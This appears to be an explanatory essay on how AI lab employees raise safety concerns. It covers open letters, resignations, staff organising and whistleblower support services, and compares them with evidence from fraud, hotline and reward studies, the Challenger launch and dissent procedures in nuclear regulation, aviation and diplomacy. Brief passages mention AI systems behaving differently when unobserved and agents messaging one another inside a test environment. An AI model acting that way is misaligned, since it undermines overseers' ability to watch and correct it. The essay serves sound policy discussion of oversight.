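On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

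1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with a person's vested financial benefits.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns about risks with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

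The first principle would cover blocking a former employee from selling her shares as well as cancelling them. The fourth goes furthest, because the signatories wanted staff to be free to go public until an adequate anonymous process exists. They accepted that once there is one, staff should use it first.

One signatory, William Saunders, distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A trade secret would help another organisation copy a system. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give nobody a competitive advantage, such as the date of a hacking test, which would hardly help a rival. An engineer whose lab had ignored her report could therefore publicly disclose that a test was missing without revealing anything about the model's design.

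OpenAI said it agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It had opened its anonymous hotline and dropped most of its non-disparagement terms before the letter. The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower protection covers only illegal activity. California's SB 53 has since closed part of that gap, and Senator Grassley's bill would close more. The letter may have helped persuade lawmakers, but they were also responding to the exit agreements and the SEC complaint. No lab appears to have adopted the fourth principle.

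### Pacing the Frontier

The next major letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had far more signatures and asked much less of the companies. It was published on 28 July 2026 by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder notes that they wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

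The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the letter and accepted that the world may at some point need to pace the development of frontier models, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

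Management helped write the letter, so it was hardly a challenge to them. Researchers did learn from it that many colleagues and several executives shared their worry, which could make it easier to raise the subject at work. But the companies promised nothing that staff could later accuse them of breaking. Even with such senior support, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may dislike publicity, while others may have worried about how a manager or future employer would react.

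OpenAI slowed some of its training in August, and in late September six companies promised the White House that they would "self-police" AI development. Neither step is the international effort that the letter's signatories requested. The letter may have made a slowdown easier to defend in public, but nobody has shown that it caused one. OpenAI gave security reasons for its slowdown, and Altman said he had discussed pacing with White House officials himself.

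### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon considered their safety work inadequate for the pressure the labs are under, but did not call it fake. He believed researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

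Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. This gives his warning some credibility, because he no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises. He still has shares in OpenAI, though, so a sceptic who thinks talk of extinction is advertising for AI could argue that he might profit from it. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he also calls for more coordination between companies and suggests that a temporary pause in improving models could be necessary.

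Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that an Anthropic employee wrote "It's what we've all been saying" in a group chat seen by The New York Times, and another said Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Six people told them that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. The longer version of their article in The Irish Times describes similar conversations among staff of OpenAI, Meta and Google, in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners.

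Coxon's posts clearly set off this round of discussion among employees, but the worry was older. Nine people said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after the July attack to discuss what to do. Some employees who stayed in their jobs also spoke out under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

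Coxon's influence on executives is harder to establish. That week Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that Saturday Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Coxon may have led them to speak sooner, but both had supported the idea in July, and Altman's offer still depended on other companies slowing down too. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and people familiar with the matter said they feared that an agreement to slow down could break antitrust law. Representative Ro Khanna called the outpouring "a wake-up call" and proposed an AI regulatory agency, which Congress has not created.

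### Organising inside the companies

Two days after Coxon's resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The group began as a side project and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that some might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

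Unlike a single letter, a standing group could follow up on a lab's promise after the press has lost interest. If a lab had promised staff three days' notice before giving a model new permissions, members could record each time it failed to give notice and raise the pattern together, so no individual would have to accuse a manager alone. The coalition does not appear to have published its membership or announced any concession from a lab, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

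### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the end of September 2026, about when the company dismissed the three safety researchers. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. This experience put him in a good position to judge how the company's evidence about risk compared with the pace of its launches.

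In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his two demands. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that systems significantly more capable than today's would behave safely when nobody was watching, before anyone built them.

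OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. It signed agreements with four of them in November. Robinson's essay may have added pressure, but Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators weeks earlier in an essay that Altman quickly endorsed. OpenAI does not appear to have accepted Robinson's second demand, which could stop it from building stronger models for years.

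### Getting advice before going public

An employee who isn't sure what she has found needs advice more than publicity. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions without giving their names or any confidential information. The engineer with the missing hacking test might ask, "If a developer tests one version of a model and then trains it further, when is the old result still valid?" An expert could answer this without knowing which lab she works for. If the answer were "almost always", she might decide she had no danger to report.

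Psst, a nonprofit that supports technology workers, runs an encrypted "digital safe" where people can leave information without publishing it. Its legal team can look for deposits that match. For example, one employee may know that a test is missing and another that a manager brought the launch forward, and each may think their own information is too minor to report. If the two deposits match, Psst can offer to connect the employees so that neither has to come forward alone.

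Both organisations can help people find a lawyer, which matters because federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to an independent expert who is not a lawyer. Employees can make contact more safely from their own device and network, because a company laptop may record the contact. Advisers can't prevent a dismissal, and there is little public evidence of how often their help has led a lab to change a decision.

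### Can public warnings mislead?

Readers of a public warning usually can't see the evidence behind it. When the Right to Warn letter appeared, Platformer complained that its signatories offered few details. Daniel Kokotajlo made one specific complaint in The New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought the signatories' focus on legal protection missed a more important conversation about AI's effects on society.

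The signatories reply in the letter that broad confidentiality agreements block them from voicing their concerns. Someone who might lose her savings for giving details can reasonably ask for protection first. Kokotajlo's complaint was also better founded than it looked, since Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. But contracts don't excuse every vague warning, because an employee can often describe a danger without revealing a secret.

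Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. Someone who saw only that an Anthropic researcher had quit because AI "could kill us all" might wrongly assume he had found a hidden test result or a broken safety rule. Hubinger's 10% is likewise a personal estimate that no experiment has measured. Insiders can prevent some of this confusion by separating what they saw from what they predict. A company that thinks a warning lacks context can publish the missing evidence, which the person who resigned usually cannot.

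### Leaving or staying

Every resignation over safety also removes a critic from the company. Fortune (2024) named eight people, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left OpenAI in the months after the heads of its Superalignment team resigned. A leader who found the critics tiresome may have been relieved, and could replace them with people who objected less.

People who leave also lose access to new inside information. Buck estimates that people with inside access to a company know about developments roughly 2.5 months ahead of outsiders. If that is right, much of what Coxon knew about unreleased models was probably out of date by the end of November. Hubinger can still read new test results and argue about them with the people running the tests.

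Staying helps only if an employee can influence something. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in OpenAI's thinking, but that the company's speed made this nearly impossible. An employee whose objections are never answered gives up little influence by leaving, and she can then criticise the company without risking her job. Coxon's departure also encouraged some of his former colleagues to speak out, so the labs may have gained more open internal critics than they lost.

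What people do after resigning also matters. Tech Brew (2026) describes two resignations in February. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT and wrote in The New York Times that she expected the company's promises about the ads to weaken. Readers can check that prediction. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic saying he had felt constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. He had every right to do so, but his decision meant the industry lost a critic on the outside as well as the inside.

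### When executives agree with their critics

Executives may repeat their critics' warnings without changing anything. In September the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded to the lab leaders' calls for a slowdown with *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

Wiblin gives an example from later that autumn, when Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model. The government would have to prove to a single federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also bar states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin found the draft hard to reconcile with Amodei's public warnings, though he understood why a company in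 conflict with the Trump administration would not want to give it broad powers.

Anthropic defended the draft at length. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, but described the problem as one of communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. When Wiblin wrote, the company did not appear willing to let states halt a model themselves.

Anthropic employees who object to the bill can still quote the warnings of their own chief executive, Amodei, as Wiblin urged them to do. They also have a personal interest in the wording, since overriding California's rules on safety plans could weaken their own legal protection. But Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted the draft so privately that both insiders and outsiders had little chance to object.

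## Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied what happens when employees speak up in accounting, government contracting and workplace safety, where court files, fines and hotline logs go back decades. AI labs have no comparable record. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) give three reasons why employees in general keep quiet: they often don't know that a regulator takes reports, doubt that it will investigate, or fear their employer.

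### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought it to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's own management or board. Employees accounted for 17% of these, more than any other group, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

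The researchers attribute much of this to access to information. Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while investors have to look for it. Inside information raised the probability of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points, although the effect disappeared when the researchers gave bigger frauds more weight.

The main weakness is that the sample contains only frauds that became public. It omits any fraud that an employee persuaded her company to stop early, and any that nobody noticed. The 17% may also be too low, because the researchers credited the press whenever an article named no source, and some of those articles may have started with a secret tip from an employee.

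### What hotline reports predict

A large number of internal reports can mean that a company has many problems or that its staff trust the hotline. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. Stubben and Welch summarised an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). In that version, an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the difference between an average firm and one with more hotline use than five in six firms, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements.

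These are associations. A well-run firm may both encourage reports and break fewer rules, in which case the hotline contributes little to compliance. Most hotline reports have nothing to do with technical danger. Mitratech's *2026 State of Ethics Hotlines Report* (2026), which uses the vendor's own data, classifies half of all reports in 2025 as workplace conduct. Firms may therefore have avoided lawsuits mainly by settling harassment complaints early.

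*Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) has two other findings that bear more directly on the engineer who found no hacking test. Second-hand reports were more useful on average for avoiding lawsuits and fines, because first-hand reports were often about minor matters such as a broken thermostat. Reports with few details were also particularly useful, since some people hold back until they have met someone they trust. A lab that dismisses a report because the engineer did not run the tests herself, or because she left out details to protect her identity, may be discarding the most useful kind of report.

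A hotline can also fail for mundane reasons. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) sent four test inquiries about alleged misconduct to nearly 250 firms. At a fifth of them, he ran into obstacles such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email, and about 10% did not respond promptly. An earlier version of the paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, found that firms with recent regulatory sanctions and predicted weaknesses in their controls were more likely to discourage anonymity. His method measures whether a firm answers but cannot establish whether it would fix a real problem.

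According to the Ethics Resource Center (2010), an American research group, only three in 100 internal reports of misconduct went to company hotlines. A lab that counted only its hotline reports would therefore miss most of the objections its staff raise.

### Rewards and the cost of losing a job

Under the American False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied more than 5,000 such lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals-court decisions had made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the country at different times, so the study could compare courts bound by a decision with courts that were not.

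Higher rewards brought 6.9% more lawsuits. After the decisions, the Justice Department investigated cases for 36.5% longer and a larger share ended in a settlement, which is evidence against critics' prediction that the extra cases would be worthless. The researchers also found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had told their company first. Their data cover only fraud against the government and exclude complaints that firms resolved internally.

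Dyck and colleagues found a similar pattern. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Rewards are more often available in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was.

Companies also face larger penalties in cases with whistleblowers. *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (ASU News, 2017) reports that firms paid $30.5 million in cases with a whistleblower and $8.7 million in cases without one. However, the researchers could not tell whether regulators had used the whistleblowers' information, and larger frauds probably have more witnesses.

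Governments can also encourage reports by reducing the income workers lose when they are dismissed. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in unemployment benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties. These effects occurred mostly at firms where retaliation was more likely. The rise in violations suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. Unemployment benefits replaced a meaningful part of lost wages in these workplaces, but they would not do so for an AI researcher.

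### How often reporters suffer

Estimates of how often whistleblowers face retaliation range from 15% to about 80%, largely because researchers asked different people. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2009 survey of American workers, 15% of those who had reported misconduct perceived retaliation, most commonly a cold shoulder or verbal abuse. The figure was 22% in the 2011 survey, according to the CFA Institute, an association for investment professionals. Among whistleblowers who sued under the False Claims Act, only 21% described no retaliation, and more than a third said their employer had fired them. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of employee whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

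The last figure comes from only 17 people. Dyck and colleagues give the share of employees who concealed their identity as both 45% and 37%, but only 37% fits the 17 named people in their 27 cases. The lawsuits have a different bias, because people rarely sue over a complaint that went well, and someone who sues may gain by describing the employer's conduct as retaliation. An engineer who tells her manager about a missing test is probably more like the people surveyed, and one who writes to the attorney general is more like those who sued.

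The 2011 survey also suggests that more workers keep quiet for fear of retaliation than suffer it. Of every 1,000 workers, about 450 had seen wrongdoing. About 290 reported it, and 64 of those said they had suffered retaliation. About 160 kept quiet, and about 72 of those gave fear of retaliation as a reason. A lab that counts only proven cases of retaliation would miss the people who kept quiet out of fear.

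Long-term financial harm to whistleblowers looks smaller than their individual accounts suggest. Dey and colleagues compared False Claims Act whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same firm. The whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6%, or $6,500, lower in later years, while they could expect a reward of about $140,000. But the researchers seem to have inferred each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood, so they would miss a large pay cut if the person stayed in the same house.

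### The Challenger launch

None of these studies measures what happens when employees have the evidence, report it to the right people and are overruled. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended that NASA postpone the next morning's launch of Challenger. The rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints stiffened in the cold. The engineers did not want to launch below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, and overnight temperatures were forecast to fall well below freezing. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed seal could kill people.

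NASA officials on the conference call challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers approved the launch without the engineers' agreement. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

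The engineers had access to the data, but nobody had arranged it in the most convincing way. The group compared only flights with O-ring damage, and because one of those had been warm, cold did not look decisive. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the case, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

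A contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Boisjoly testified that he and his colleagues had to prove that night that it was unsafe. The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers had objected. A rule requiring any written objection to be sent to those officials might have stopped the launch, even if Thiokol's managers had acted the same way.

### Three procedures that require a response

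The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, has a procedure for employees who disagree with one of its established safety positions. The NRC calls such a disagreement a differing professional opinion.

1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter with her supervisor. If that fails, she files a written opinion that describes the position she disputes and what could go wrong.
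2. A programme manager checks that the subject qualifies and sends the opinion to the head of her office or region.
3. That official appoints three reviewers, one of them from names the employee proposes.
4. The reviewers interview her, examine the evidence and write a report.
5. The head of the office decides and must reply to her in writing. The agency's target is about 120 days, which managers can extend.
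6. She can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, and can ask the agency to publish the file.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in July 2013 to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner proved that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The reviewers disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout, but Peck received a reasoned answer that outside experts could later read. The procedure does not remove the fear of retaliation, since some NRC employees have said that raising differing views harmed their careers.

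Aviation's confidential reporting system is for mistakes and near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Another airline's pilots had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but their company had warned only its own crews. The Federal Aviation Administration responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, and had NASA run it so that pilots would not be reporting their own mistakes to their regulator.

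A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can send NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. Specialists read the report, contact her if they have questions, then return the strip and remove identifying details. They alert the FAA or the airlines to urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that she filed the report within ten days and the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.

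NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, and the recipients of its warnings do not have to act. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often a mistake occurs. No one has a good estimate of how many accidents the system has prevented.

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for disagreements over foreign policy. A diplomat sends a message to the department's Policy Planning Staff, which passes it to the secretary of state and other senior officials. Under the department's rules, the staff should acknowledge the message within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules forbid reprisals.

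Diplomats have seldom visibly changed a policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel. In 2016, 51 of them called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not order any. In 2017, about 1,000 signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave. In July 2021, 23 members of the Kabul embassy's staff warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. It fell a month later, before the latest date a reply would have been due. The messages are confidential, so others may have changed policy without the public knowing.

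### What carries over to AI labs

Employees at AI labs should also have better access to information than outsiders, and their advantage may be larger than in other industries because outsiders have no audited accounts or routine inspections to work from. But an employee shut out of a project loses that advantage. Dyck and colleagues found that employees uncovered fewer frauds in industries with taller hierarchies, which is consistent with the idea that people far from a decision learn less about it.

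The link between hotline reports and lawsuits is much harder to apply to frontier labs. Researchers detected it across about 1,000 firms, and comparing report counts among only a handful of labs would prove little. Soltes's method transfers easily because it doesn't require comparing firms. A lab's board could have someone submit an invented report of a missing test and see who replied and how long it took.

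The small number of labs would also weaken an aviation-style reporting system. Removing a pilot's name, airline and date from a report hides her among hundreds of thousands of other pilots, but a report that 1,200 agents had exchanged messages inside a test environment would identify the lab and perhaps the team. Labs could still use such a system to warn one another about failures, but they could not promise the same anonymity.

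Existing reward programmes would probably work least well at AI labs. They pay whistleblowers a share of the money a government recovers, so someone who reports a danger that breaks no law receives nothing. California's SB 53 offers no reward, and even a reward of 30% of its maximum $1 million penalty would be $300,000, a tenth of the $3 million in shares from the earlier example.

Those shares also give an employee a reason to keep quiet. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances, and that the misreporting companies that granted more were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. The study covered 784 shareholder actions against 663 companies, according to CFO magazine. The options averaged 2.49% of the company's shares at misreporting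 firms and 1.62% at comparable ones. In a published discussion of the study, Sloan (2016) called the evidence largely circumstantial, and the correlation does not prove that the options caused the silence.

The concern is still plausible for labs. Share prices in the fraud study fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the disclosure. A similar fall would cost an employee with $3 million in shares $600,000, more than four times the expected reward under the False Claims Act. If her colleagues held similar amounts, her disclosure would cost them money too, and they might shun her even if her managers treated her fairly.

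The broader lesson of the unemployment study, that people report more when losing a job costs them less, should still apply at AI labs. Unemployment benefits would make no difference to someone with millions in shares, but a lab could let an employee's shares keep vesting while an independent person reviews her dismissal.

The lack of a settled standard also limits what the fraud studies can show about AI labs. When a company falsifies its accounts, investigators can usually establish the true figures later. If a lab releases a model over a researcher's objection and nothing goes wrong, the researcher may have been mistaken or the lab may have been lucky. Safety frameworks provide a partial standard, because a reviewer can check whether a lab ran the tests it promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research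 from other fields that employees perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell auditors about problems they have not raised with senior managers. It also cites a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, so admitting reviewers carries a security risk.

The NRC's procedure works better than a hotline for disputes that no test can settle, because the reviewers do not have to find that anyone broke a rule. A lab that adopted it would need at least one outside reviewer, because on a small expert team the colleagues qualified to review an objection may have built the model. The NRC's timetable is also far too slow for a lab, which could set a deadline in days rather than months and withhold any disputed permission from the model until the reviewers reply. Delay would then hold up the managers, who can shorten it by appointing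 the reviewers quickly.
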